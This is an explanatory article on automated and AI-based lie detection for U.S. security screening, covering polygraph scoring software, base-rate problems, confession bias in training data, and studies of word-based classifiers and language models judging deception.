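These limits apply to any method of detecting lies. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a paper on iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for travelers, makes the same objection to mass screening at borders, where few of the people questioned are likely to be guilty of anything serious.

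### Whether a second test compounds the errors

The critics in Sternstein's article warned that AI would compound errors. That would depend on how officials combined the AI results with the polygraph's and on whether the two made the same mistakes.

Suppose DCSA gave all 10,000 employees a second test, scored by AI, that was exactly as accurate as the first. Suppose also that the errors were independent, so that an innocent person who failed the polygraph was no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the AI test. If officials flagged only people who failed both, the chance of catching a spy would be 0.80 × 0.80, or 64 percent. The chance of flagging an innocent person would be 0.16 × 0.16, or 2.56 percent. If they flagged anyone who failed either test, the chance of missing a spy would be 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent. The chance of clearing an innocent person would be 0.84 × 0.84,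 or about 71 percent.

| Rule for flagging someone | Spies flagged, on average | Innocent employees flagged | Innocent people for each spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the only test | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Fails both tests, with independent errors | 6.4 | 256 | 40 |
| Fails either test, with independent errors | 9.6 | 2,941 | 306 |
| Fails either or both, when the tests err on the same people | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |

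The critics are therefore right if officials flag anyone who fails either test. That rule would catch one or two more spies but add more than 1,300 innocent people to the list. If officials flagged only people who failed both tests, and the tests' errors were independent, most innocent people who failed one would pass the other. Requiring both failures is also better than just making the polygraph's threshold stricter, because the second test adds information. The Council's middle setting flags 5 spies and 340 innocent employees, while the two tests together flag more spies and fewer innocent people.

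Even so, the average number of spies missed would rise from 2 to 3.6, and about 40 of every 41 people who failed both tests would be innocent. More tests would further reduce the false positives but miss more spies. If there were five equally accurate, fully independent tests and only people who failed all five were flagged, they would be about three spies and one innocent employee, and nearly seven spies would be missed.

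The two tests are also unlikely to be fully independent if both measure arousal. An innocent employee who is afraid of being accused may sweat, which the polygraph records, and have a faster pulse, which a camera can detect. A classifier trained on examiners' verdicts would also share their errors. If half of the innocent people who failed the polygraph also failed the AI test, the rule requiring both failures would flag about 799 innocent employees instead of 256. If the two tests always erred on the same people, adding the AI test would not change any results.

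It could do harm even then, because officials might take the second failure as confirmation. If they wrongly believed the errors were independent, they would think that someone who failed both tests had a one-in-41 chance of being a spy, when the true chance was still one in 200. They might be more willing to suspend that person even though they had learned nothing from the second test.

Something similar can happen when an examiner sees the software's score before judging the chart. The National Research Council warned that examiners who see one another's verdicts will agree more often, but their final decisions will probably be less accurate. Averaging separate judgments can cancel out individual quirks, whereas an examiner who defers to a program repeats its mistakes. The Council suggested using computer scoring alongside independent human scoring. For the kind of decision aid DCSA wants,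 that would mean having the examiner record a verdict before seeing the program's.

The Pentagon has already tried combining the polygraph with another measure. In a pilot study, its polygraph institute used a heat-sensing camera on the faces of 30 army trainees, some of whom had taken part in a mock crime. Researchers dropped five trainees for uncooperative or otherwise problematic behavior. The National Research Council reported that among the remaining 25, the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.88, the camera 0.70, and the two together 0.92. The improvement suggests that the camera picked up something the polygraph had missed, but 25 people are too few to establish that. The researchers also didn't test the combined method on new people. Outside collaborators published more favorable results for the camera in the journal *Nature*, but they used only some of the participants and didn't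 explain how they had chosen them.

### What researchers would need to measure

To find out whether an AI test helps, researchers would have to give it and the polygraph to the same people and know independently who was lying. They couldn't tell how far the errors overlapped from each test's accuracy alone, so they would need to count how many truthful people failed both, how many failed only one, and how many deceptive people passed each. They could then use those counts to choose a rule for combining the results.

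The participants would have to resemble the people the Pentagon screens. The National Research Council questioned whether students or military trainees could stand in for spies and saboteurs, and it wanted the sample to include truthful scientists and engineers, as well as people hiding minor violations. It noted that comparable medical studies typically include at least several hundred people in each group. Researchers rarely find that many proven liars in real polygraph cases, and they find even fewer proven spies.

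Engineers must also test a program on people whose data they did not use to build it. Otherwise the program may seem accurate because it has learned accidental features of the original group. This risk grows with the number of measures the program searches through, so a program with hundreds of them needs hundreds or thousands of people to learn from.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as a correct result. When the Department of Energy began screening workers at its nuclear weapons laboratories, 85 of the first 2,000 reacted significantly. All 85 admitted to minor infractions, and the department cleared them. Officials told the Council that the program was looking for serious breaches, which would make all 85 false positives. Yet some of its examiners seemed to count such admissions as successes. If minor infractions count, everyone who had committed one and passed was a false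 negative, and by several accounts almost every clearance holder has committed at least one. An AI program trained on these results would learn very different things depending on its engineers' definition of a correct result.

Finally, DCSA would need to know whether the tests add to what it already learns from background checks, interviews and database searches. The Council found no study that compared security decisions made with and without the polygraph. An accurate new tool could still add little if it mainly flagged people investigators would have found anyway.

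### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of screening can accept all these calculations and still want to keep the test. They argue that it draws out admissions, deters wrongdoing, and is only one source of information among several. A guest on Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs* (2026) justified keeping it as "the only tool that we've got", but expected AI to produce a better one eventually.

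#### Admissions

The evidence for admissions is the strongest of the three. The Pentagon said its counterintelligence screening produced significant information that earlier interviews and other checks of the same people had not revealed. The FBI tested about 27,000 job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 of them deceptive. Nearly 4,000 of those admitted to a disqualifying act or to leaving information out of their applications, and the rest failed on the chart alone.

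In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the CIA and the NSA used the polygraph more to encourage admissions than to detect lies, as Cumming recounted. The NSA officials who decided on clearances were most interested in what people said before and after the test.

Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi (1978) showed that the machine does not have to work to have this effect. They secretly gave students information about a test in advance. When questioned, 13 of 20 students connected to a fake lie detector admitted having received the information, compared with 1 of 20 questioned without the machine.

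Some admissions are also false. Meyer and Youngjohn (1991) showed people what appeared to be their own strong reaction to a question about a minor theft they had not committed, and 17 percent then admitted to it. If citing an AI's verdict produced more admissions, some of the extra ones might be false too. Agencies could learn more from their own examinations by recording whether each admission came before or after the test, and whether it concerned the question that produced a reaction. The Council found that they did not sort admissions this way.

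#### Deterrence

There is much less evidence for deterrence. The best-known story is about John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers reportedly advised him not to accept any promotion that would require a polygraph test. If the story is true, the test kept Walker out of some sensitive jobs, but it did not stop him from spying in a job that didn't require it.

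The National Research Council found no direct research on whether polygraph testing deters anyone. It thought deterrence was plausible because drug use in the armed forces fell after they introduced frequent random drug tests. By the same reasoning, unpredictable polygraph tests should deter more people than tests on a fixed schedule. Testing may also lead honest people to avoid security jobs for fear of a false positive. An accurate test would reassure them, but a test that only had a reputation for accuracy would reassure them only until it lost that reputation.

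#### One source among several

Defenders also say that a failed test is only a reason to look further. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way. A mammogram may lead to a biopsy, even though most of the women it flags do not have cancer. On this view, it could be worth investigating 200 people to find one spy, as long as nobody treated all 200 as guilty. The Department of Energy has long said that it will not punish anyone solely because of a polygraph result, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* still restricts what it may do with one.

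The comparison with medicine works only if the second step is more accurate than the first. A biopsy can usually settle whether a growth is cancerous, but the Council knew of no equivalent test for spying. A detailed investigation can serve instead if the spy has left evidence to find. At the Energy Department, further investigation almost always cleared people who had made no admission. The Council also could not find a written standard at any agency for weighing polygraph results against other information. At the CIA, several hundred officers were once in effect suspended, some for years, over unresolved polygraph results, even though nobody had proved anything against them.

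### What a passed test is worth

Officials can also put too much faith in people who pass. In the Council's example, an employee starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing at the 80 percent setting lowers that to about one in 4,200. Passing at the strictest setting lowers it only to about one in 1,245, because most of the spies pass too. Yet the Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion.

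Some agencies acted on that belief by giving new employees who had passed the polygraph full access to classified material before their background investigations were complete. The Council also heard that people might watch their colleagues less carefully in offices where everyone had passed. CBS News reported that Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the Council's committee, warned that overconfidence could lead agencies to neglect periodic security reviews. If that happened, a spy who passed would be safer from detection than if there had been no test. Software that made the polygraph seem more scientific without making it more accurate would increase this danger.

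In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped testing applicants and employees without a specific cause, such as foreign ties found in a counterintelligence evaluation, though employees picked for a random evaluation could still face a test. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the number of employees subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. With fewer people tested, fewer innocent people would fail. If the evaluations picked out real warning signs, a larger share of the people tested would also be guilty, so a failed test would be stronger evidence of guilt even if the polygraph were no more accurate.

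## Computer scoring of pulse, breathing and sweat

The AI scoring in DCSA's $30.3 million request would probably use the signals that examiners already score by hand: breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweat. Computers have been able to score these for decades, and by 1997 at least five programs could produce a verdict from a polygraph recording. Some newer programs do the same job with neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns.

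### From a recording to a probability

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed one scoring program, PolyScore, using recordings from criminal cases that the Pentagon's polygraph institute supplied. The National Research Council described how the program works, as far as the laboratory would disclose it.

PolyScore first removes slow drifts unrelated to the questions by subtracting the average of the surrounding minute from each point in the skin and blood-pressure signals. It also drops stretches that look distorted, for instance because the person moved, though the examiner can override this. With the Computerized Polygraph System (CPS), a program based on research at the University of Utah, the examiner has to remove the distortions by hand, so an automated score can still depend on a person's judgment.

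Next, the program reduces each reaction to a few numbers, called features. One is how far the skin's conductance rises after a question. Another is the length of the line that breathing traces on the chart, which gets shorter when someone breathes less deeply. An examiner can see the rise in conductance on the chart but cannot easily measure the length of the breathing line.

The program then compares the person's reactions to the relevant questions with their reactions to the comparison questions. Suppose a person's skin reaction averages 6 units on the comparison questions and reaches 8 on a relevant one, and their reactions typically vary by 4 units. The difference is 2 units, or 0.5 when divided by the usual variation. This division puts people who sweat heavily and people who hardly sweat on the same scale.

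Finally, the program multiplies each difference by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the difference is 0.3 for blood volume and −0.2 for breathing, which has become shallower. With rounded weights from an early version of PolyScore, the calculation is:

score = (5.5 × 0.5) + (3.1 × 0.3) + (−2.6 × −0.2) = 4.2

probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−4.2) = 98.5 percent

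Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The reactions are invented, and the example leaves out two pulse measures and a fixed starting value. PolyScore labeled a chart deceptive if the probability was above 95 percent and truthful if it was below 5 percent, so this chart would be labeled deceptive. If the skin reaction to the relevant question had been 7 units instead of 8, the probability would have been about 94 percent and the chart inconclusive.

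PolyScore and CPS both start with even odds that a person is deceptive. The 98.5 percent in the example means that those odds have risen to about 67 to 1. But if only one employee in 1,000 in a screening test is a spy, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same chart implies only about a 6 percent chance of spying. An examiner who saw "98.5 percent" on a screen could be badly misled. The Council said it was unclear which starting odds and cutoffs would suit security screening.

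### How well the early programs worked

For one version of PolyScore, the laboratory considered about 10,000 features but had only 1,488 cases to help choose among them. With so many candidates, some will separate liars from truthful people by luck. Using several hundred real charts from the Pentagon, the Council easily made programs that seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, but it warned that such programs often do worse on new charts than programs that use a few simple features. The laboratory checked its models on a quarter of the cases, which it had set aside, but it would not tell the Council which 22 features it had finally chosen, so the Council could not verify its claims.

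Other developers used far fewer features. The developers of CPS started with 12 and ended up with three: the size of the skin reaction, the rise in the blood-pressure signal, and the length of the breathing line. The Pentagon institute's own Objective Scoring System used almost the same three, according to Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*

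The Council knew of only one attempt to compare the programs independently. Dollins, Krapohl and Dutton (2000) sent recordings from 97 criminal cases to the developers of five programs, who did not know which suspects had lied. The programs flagged 41 to 50 of the 56 deceptive people and cleared 22 to 28 of the 41 truthful ones. The other results were wrong or inconclusive. The differences between the programs were small enough to be due to chance.

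All five programs wrongly flagged the same three truthful people. If their errors had been independent, the chance of even one such case would have been less than one in 200. Running several programs on the same chart would therefore protect a truthful person much less than if their errors were independent.

An early result for screening looked much better. The laboratory was adapting PolyScore to the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which suits a computer because its format varies less than that of criminal examinations. In preliminary results from 716 tests, the program flagged 15 of 20 deceptive people and only 4 of 696 truthful ones. The Council inferred that the program might achieve 70 percent sensitivity with 99 percent specificity. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, such a program would flag 7 spies and about 100 innocent people, compared with 1,598 innocent people in the Council's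 example.

However, 20 deceptive people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the laboratory had not yet tested the program on the cases it was holding back for a final check. The Council also considered it a major problem to establish independently who had been lying.

### Why confessions make a test look better

The same problem affects most collections of real polygraph recordings. Researchers often rely on confessions to learn who was guilty, and examiners press for a confession mainly when a chart seems to show deception. The test result therefore affects which cases researchers can later use to measure the test's accuracy.

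Suppose 200 guilty suspects take a test that is no more accurate than a coin toss. About 100 fail, and 40 of those confess under questioning. The other 100 pass and go home. Researchers who later collect the cases confirmed by confession find 40 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, so the test seems to have caught every guilty suspect.

Errors about innocent people also tend to be left out of the sample. An innocent suspect who fails has nothing to confess, and investigators may stop looking for anyone else. If the suspect passes, investigators move on to other suspects, one of whom may confess, so the case is more likely to enter the sample. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* likewise warns that confessions are a problematic standard because they may depend on the test's outcome.

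Developers who build a program from such cases train it mostly on charts that examiners read correctly, which are probably the clearest ones, and then measure its accuracy on more charts of the same kind. PolyScore's developers also counted some suspects as truthful because two or more examiners had agreed that they were. The Council rejected such agreement as proof.

Krapohl and colleagues drew on 3,349 examinations by the Army's criminal investigators from 1995 to 1997. They compared guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught by other means, and found no significant difference between them. This is some evidence against the idea that people who confess have unusually clear charts. But a guilty suspect who passed and then escaped detection would be in neither group. Investigators may also look harder for evidence against someone who failed, so the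 test result can affect who is caught even without a confession.

Published accuracy figures also often leave out inconclusive charts. *Human and computer decision-making in PDD* (2012) reported that computer decisions were correct for 81.5 percent of truthful suspects and 87.9 percent of deceptive ones, after excluding the 26.5 percent of results that were inconclusive. If the inconclusive rate was the same in both groups, the computer correctly classified only about 60 percent of the truthful suspects and 65 percent of the deceptive ones.

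The American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2020) described a smaller test on 30 confirmed cases from the Pentagon's archive. A program that automated a hand-scoring method, the Empirical Scoring System, was 92.9 percent accurate, excluding inconclusive results. In each group of 15 people, it classified 13 correctly and one incorrectly, and one chart was inconclusive.

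### Neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Experiments with volunteers avoid the confession problem, because the researchers know who lied. In a Korean experiment described in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (Heo and Hwang, 2025), some volunteers stole a ring from an office desk and others only cleaned the desk. All of them then took a polygraph test about the theft, and they earned the most money if the test supported their story. The researchers discarded 13 of 91 recordings because the volunteers had moved too much, which left 42 deceptive volunteers and 36 truthful ones.

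Their program learned from the recorded signals instead of from a short list of features. One part of its network compressed each signal, and another followed how the signals changed over time. The network gave a probability of deception for each pair of comparison and relevant questions, and the program added up the nine results for each person. It classified 77 of the 78 people correctly, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

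The network would probably be less accurate on new people. Heo and Hwang divided the experiment's 702 question pairs, nine from each person, into ten parts, and repeatedly trained the network on nine parts and tested it on the tenth. They do not report keeping each person's pairs in the same part. If they divided the pairs at random, the network would usually have trained on about seven of a person's other eight pairs before being tested on the ninth. Since all nine had the same label, the network could have given the right answer by recognizing the person's heartbeat or breathing, without finding any sign of deception. Heo and Hwang also used these data to choose the best of five network designs, which tends to overstate the chosen design's accuracy.

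They compared their network with PolyScore and with OSS-3, a later version of the Objective Scoring System. Both did far worse, but neither had been trained on data from this experiment and its newly built polygraph. PolyScore flagged 88 percent of deceptive suspects in the 1997 comparison but only 40 percent of deceptive volunteers in Korea. The 1997 cases were probably easier, and the software may have changed, but the gap shows how much a program's results can vary from one setting to another. The Korean network might lose as much accuracy elsewhere.

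A Romanian system, NeuroPolygraph, combines a neural network with written scoring rules. Rad, Paraschiv and colleagues tested it on 20 volunteers, half of whom had stolen banknotes in a staged theft (*An AI-Agent-based, Neural Network system for automated polygraph scoring*, 2026). It classified 19 correctly but missed one thief, whose probability of deception it put at 49.8 percent, just under the threshold. The paper does not report which charts the network was trained on or whether they came from people other than the volunteers, so the system's accuracy on unseen cases is unknown.

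In this table, an inconclusive result does not count as correct.

| Program | People tested | Deceptive people flagged | Truthful people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | 97 suspects in confirmed criminal cases | 41 of 56 | 28 of 41 |
| PolyScore | The same 97 suspects | 49 of 56 | 26 of 41 |
| Automated Empirical Scoring System | 30 people in confirmed cases from the Pentagon's archive | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
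| PolyScore | 78 Korean volunteers in a staged theft | 17 of 42 | 15 of 36 |
| OSS-3 | The same 78 volunteers | 24 of 42 | 28 of 36 |
| Korean neural network | The same 78 volunteers | 41 of 42 | 36 of 36 |
| NeuroPolygraph | 20 Romanian volunteers in a staged theft | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two new systems were tested on too few people to support using them in screening, even if their results held for new people. By the usual 95 percent standard, a program that clears 36 out of 36 truthful people could still have a false positive rate of up to about 8 percent, and one that clears ten out of ten could have a rate of up to about 26 percent. In the Council's example, the rate would have to be about 0.08 percent, a hundredth of that 8 percent, for half of those who failed to be spies.

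Neither experiment compared the software with human examiners. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, hand scoring gave the right answer for 30 of 34 volunteers, after the examiner had excluded five whose charts showed problems such as deliberate deep breathing. But this was a concealed information test on different people, so the result is only a rough guide to human accuracy and cannot show whether software is better. PolyScore's developers claimed that it matched experienced examiners at identifying deceptive people and beat them at identifying truthful ones, but the Council found little evidence that computer scoring had achieved its potential.

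The Romanian system also shows how a language model could be used in a polygraph program without reading the charts. Rad and colleagues used Gemini Pro, a Google language model, to build the interface and the software that coordinates the scoring steps. A separate network scores the signals. DCSA's statement that its research does not involve large language models seems to rule out running one as a coordinator, but it is less clear whether it rules out using one to write the software.

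### Reading the body from a distance

In 2008 researchers at the Pentagon's polygraph school at Fort Jackson, then called the Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment (DACA), were working on ways to question people without attaching anything to them. Glasch (2008), in an article reprinted in *DACA Research Update*, described a camera that measured heat in different areas of the face and a laser that the operator would point at the carotid artery in the neck to detect stress. The researchers were also developing eye scanners and an on-screen character to ask the questions.

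Troy Brown, the school's research director, gave practical reasons for the work. Attached sensors make people uncomfortable, and a blood-pressure cuff becomes painful if it stays inflated, which limits how long questioning can last. Without attached sensors, interviews could be longer and more natural. But he said that no device measures deception, and that the new devices were far from ready for use in the field. Dean Pollina, another researcher at the school, said that a bodily change might mean only that the person was paying attention or had seen something they found important.

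Little public evidence has appeared since then that such sensors can detect lies. The institute's earlier pilot study found the heat-sensing camera less accurate than the polygraph, and the National Research Council judged that the study gave no acceptable scientific support for using the camera. No accuracy figure for the laser appears to be public. *Truth and Trust* (2025), a study of bodily reactions to fake news, mentions early evidence that noninvasive measurements can help automated lie detection. But noninvasive sensors can still touch the skin, so this evidence may not apply to cameras.

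Blood absorbs light, so the color of the skin changes slightly with each heartbeat, and a camera or a finger sensor can use this effect to measure the pulse. When Heo and Hwang added a light-based pulse signal to their network, it flagged 41 of the 42 deceptive volunteers, up from 37. The extra signal may have helped the network either to detect deception or to recognize individual people.

A camera that measures only pulse and breathing would miss the skin's electrical response, the signal to which the older programs, PolyScore and CPS, both gave the most weight. In the worked example above, leaving out the skin reading would lower the probability of deception from 98.5 to about 81 percent, which is inconclusive. Engineers could choose new weights for the remaining signals, but this would not recover the missing information. The Altec prototype, which tracks pore activity, might supply some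 of it.

Sensors can also measure arousal more directly than the polygraph does. Some measure how strongly the heart contracts, for example, which gives a clearer picture of the nerves that drive it. The Council saw theoretical reasons to expect these sensors to measure arousal better, but it pointed out that worry about a false accusation could affect their readings too. If so, a more precise reading would still not show whether a person was lying or was afraid of being wrongly accused.

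The laboratory that developed PolyScore has published criticism of the polygraph. In *National Security and the Assessment of Individual Credibility* (2017), Happel, Spitaletta and colleagues cited a typical assessment in which the comparison question test caught 75 percent of guilty people but cleared only 50 percent of innocent ones. They expected major improvements to require basic research into how deception in the brain affects the rest of the body, and found that scientists had done very little of it.

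To show that a sensor detects lying, researchers would need to compare liars with truthful people who were just as afraid of failing. If software could tell the two groups apart among people who were not in its training data, it would be detecting more than fear. Staged thefts are a poor test because a volunteer who has stolen nothing and risks only part of a payment has little reason to be afraid.

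## Laboratory experiments on words, voices and faces

Software can also look for signs of lying in what people say and how they say it. In September DCSA excluded voice and facial-expression analysis from its current polygraph research, but it did not exclude simple classifiers that analyze words. The federal council that oversees security-clearance reform had already paid for an experiment with such classifiers, and the research institute RAND published the results in October 2022.

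### Counting words in interviews about Edward Snowden

RAND recruited 103 people to read about Edward Snowden, who leaked classified information from the National Security Agency in 2013. Some read the story as a news report and others as a memo marked as containing sensitive information. According to ASIS International's *Sweet Little Lies*, the researchers told 58 participants to lie about what they had read and the other 45 to tell the truth.

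Former FBI agents then interviewed them by video call or text chat. The agents asked them to recall the full story, describe what they had seen and heard, say how they had felt while reading, and add anything they had left out. Speech-recognition software transcribed the video interviews, and people checked the results against the recordings. The researchers used the transcripts to train four models.

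| Model | What it measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | How often a person used each common word | 76 percent |
| Chat and video word vectors | The same kind of count, in transcripts from both kinds of interview | 72 percent |
| Linguistic stance | How often a person used words from categories such as uncertainty or anger | 64 percent |
| Metadata | Speaking pace, word length and similar features | 63 percent |

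A program that called everyone a liar would have been right 56 percent of the time, because 58 of the 103 participants were lying. If the models judged all 103 people, the best one got about 78 right, 20 more than that program would have, and the metadata model got only about seven more than the program. Because the sample was small, the best model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 67 to 83 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard.

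Counting words is a very simple method, in which the program learns a weight for how often a person uses each common word. In these interviews truth-tellers said "I" more often and liars said "you" more often. Liars also used more words that express uncertainty, such as "maybe", which fits the theory that lying is mentally tiring. But the researchers noted that in other studies liars used "you" less than truth-tellers did. A program that had learned from RAND's interviews to treat "you" as a sign of lying would misjudge the people in those studies.

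The models also worked better on men than on women when the researchers trained them separately by gender. Men used "I" less when they were lying, and women were more likely to call Snowden a "man". All the interviewers were men, so the gap in performance could come from how women responded to a male interviewer. It could also be chance, since the sample was small and each gender made up only about half of it. RAND's researchers took the gap seriously because about a quarter of clearance applicants are women and most background investigators are men. They warned that misusing such models could lead to unequal rejection rates, according to *Identifying lies to improve security* (2022), a summary on the Catalan government blog Notes de Seguretat.

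Marek Posard, one of the researchers, said the study showed that these tools "can work in a controlled environment" and that he hoped others would repeat it with more people. The team recommended that the government test word counting on more interview data and check the models for bias by race, gender and age. RAND's *Looking for Lies* describes the models as a way to "augment" existing investigations. Posard imagined applicants answering basic questions by chat and a model flagging some answers for a human investigator to follow up.

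The models would have to work on other topics before anyone could use them that way. Every participant talked about the same short story, which didn't involve them. Clearance applicants talk about their own jobs, debts, travels and friends, which differ from person to person. The words that separated liars from truth-tellers in talk about Snowden may do little to identify someone who is hiding a gambling debt.

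### Different speakers and mostly true stories

Researchers at Columbia University studied lies in interviews before RAND did. They built a collection of recorded conversations in English between native speakers of American English and of Mandarin Chinese. Levitan (2019) concluded in a Columbia doctoral thesis, *Deception in Spoken Dialogue*, that the field had produced few objective successes despite extensive efforts. Julia Hirschberg, a Columbia computer scientist whose work on the subject has mostly been for the government, was more hopeful. She told *Communications of the ACM* that machine learning was promising as long as there was good test data for each situation.

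Culture affects the words that programs count. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than truth-tellers did, while liars from more collectivist cultures used it more. People speaking a second language may also give simpler, less detailed accounts because speaking it takes more effort, and programs often treat both as signs of lying. A program could therefore mistake a truthful applicant who grew up speaking another language for a liar.

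A further difficulty is that many lies are mostly true. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to write a true account of an event in their lives, such as a job interview or the end of a relationship, and another account that changed some details to gain an advantage. Someone who had been in a car accident, for example, exaggerated the damage to claim more money. The writers then marked the false parts, which made up about a third of the words on average. They based more than a third of their lies on things that had happened to them at other times.

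Half of the accounts were deceptive, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. A program that counted words scored 55 percent. Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, scored highest, at 64 percent, after further training on accounts from the same experiment. Programs did better on accounts with more lies.

Loconte and Kleinberg also tested a language model trained in an earlier study on three large collections of true and false statements. It had scored 79 percent on those collections but scored only 56 percent on the new accounts, correctly identifying 76 percent of the true ones but only 35 percent of the deceptive ones. This test is probably closer to what vetting would require, because an applicant who wants to hide one meeting with a foreign official can describe the rest of the trip truthfully.

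### Language models as lie detectors

A chatbot can judge a transcript without any training on examples of lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four language models on 700 statements, about half of them false, from five earlier studies. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game.

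The researchers gave the models one of seven theories of deception to apply. One holds that truthful people offer details that others could check. In half of the trials the models also received relevant passages from academic work on the theory. Across 39,200 judgments the models were right 54.6 percent of the time, and the passages made no significant difference. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people judging without aids or training, who did about as well, averaging 54 percent.

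The theories affected how often the models rated statements truthful much more than how accurate the models were. Models using the theory about checkable details rated 32 percent of the statements truthful, compared with 88 percent for models using a theory that people are honest by default. An agency using such a model could therefore greatly change how many people it flagged by rewording the instructions, without getting any better at finding liars. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 73 percent depending on the theory, so some instructions made the models do much worse than guessing.

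Some earlier tests were more favorable. Markowitz and Levine describe an experiment by Miah and colleagues (2025) in which models including GPT-4o reached nearly 80 percent accuracy on courtroom testimony, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Accuracy improved when the models first saw labeled examples. But the courtroom material includes well-known cases, such as the murder trial of Jodi Arias, so a language model may have learned from news coverage who was convicted. In another experiment, Markowitz and Levine (2025) told a Google model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate, and the role made no meaningful difference to its accuracy.

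Newer language models might do better than those in these experiments, but Velutharambath and colleagues give a reason to doubt that greater general ability will be enough. They asked people to argue for a statement and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct. For example, someone who believed that camels store water in their humps was being deceptive when they argued that the humps contain fat.

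This separates lying from being wrong, a distinction that critics of the Pentagon's plans had raised, but the models could not make it. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged arguments that were deceptive with the share of deceptive arguments that were flagged, and averaged it with the same score for truthful arguments. Guessing would have scored about 0.50. The best scores on the English and German arguments were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from a higher one that came from calling everything deceptive. Larger versions of GPT and Llama did not do substantially better than smaller ones.

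One model's explanations of its mistakes often gave factual accuracy as the reason for labeling a writer honest, even though the researchers had instructed it to give intention more weight. Instructions to reason step by step made the smaller models more likely to label people deceptive but did not reliably improve their accuracy.

The experiment may be an unusually hard test, because arguing an assigned position is more like debating than ordinary lying. Someone lying about a meeting has to invent or suppress events, which could leave more traces in their words. The researchers limited their doubts to text, and mainly to lies with little at stake. Still, people who lie in security interviews often have time to prepare a coherent case, and the result suggests that preparation could hide much of what these programs are meant to detect.

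### How much words reveal

The broadest evidence comes from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which combined the results of 3,653 models from 25 years of research on programs that detect lies from text. After adjusting for studies with unequal numbers of true and false statements, it estimated average accuracy at 74.4 percent, with a 95 percent range of 71.2 to 77.4. RAND's 76 percent was therefore typical of this kind of research.

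More advanced methods helped little. Older types of language model that researchers had trained further on examples of lies did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical programs. Large language models, which researchers mostly just instructed to judge the statements, did 1.2 points worse. The literature search ended in March 2025, so these figures do not cover the newest models. But older methods, in which trained people score statements by hand for features such as sensory detail, also reach about 70 percent, which suggests that the words themselves may limit how well any method can do.

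The average also hides a large difference between experiments conducted in person or in a laboratory, where the estimate was 62 percent, and online experiments, where it was 80.5 percent. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they supply more training examples. Neither estimate is very precise, but a background interview looks more like an in-person or laboratory experiment than an online one.

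The charge that AI lie detectors lack scientific backing is therefore too sweeping for programs that analyze words. Many research teams have found that these programs can separate true from false statements better than chance, and often better than unaided people. But the same research gives little support for using a program's score to judge an individual applicant. A program that is 74 percent accurate gets about one statement in four wrong, even on the kind of material it learned from.

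Keeping a person in charge, as RAND recommended, does not necessarily solve this. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an otherwise accurate program less accurate, and others in which people relied on the program too much. They see a more immediate use for software that finds particular features, such as details an investigator could then check, without judging truthfulness.

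### What a program may learn instead

A program learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it receives, and lying may not be the only difference between them. One of the most popular collections for testing word-based programs combines real hotel reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor with fake ones that researchers paid people on a crowdsourcing site to write. A program can score well by recognizing how people write on each site. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reports they examined used such collections of reviews.

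A program may also learn to recognize topics instead of signs of lying. Suppose that in a set of interviews most of the liars talk about money and most of the truth-tellers talk about travel. A program could do well by treating the word "bank" as a sign of lying, then fail when it judged truthful people with complicated finances. In some experiments, programs that had detected lies about people's opinions did no better than chance on lies about their intentions.

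A program that analyzes video may also learn to recognize the speaker. Studies of lying on video often use a collection of 121 courtroom clips showing 56 people. *Deception Detection in Videos* (2017) points out that the same person is often lying in all of their clips or truthful in all of them. A program trained on one of a defendant's clips could therefore classify another correctly just by recognizing the face, much as the Korean polygraph network may have recognized people's heartbeats. To prevent this, the paper's experiments never used the same person's clips for both training and testing.

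A program can still use shortcuts when speakers are kept apart. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) notes that another team found gender so unevenly distributed between the truthful and deceptive courtroom clips that a program could use it to guess which were lies. Lighting, camera angle or background noise could also serve as shortcuts if the lies mostly came from one courtroom and the truths from another.

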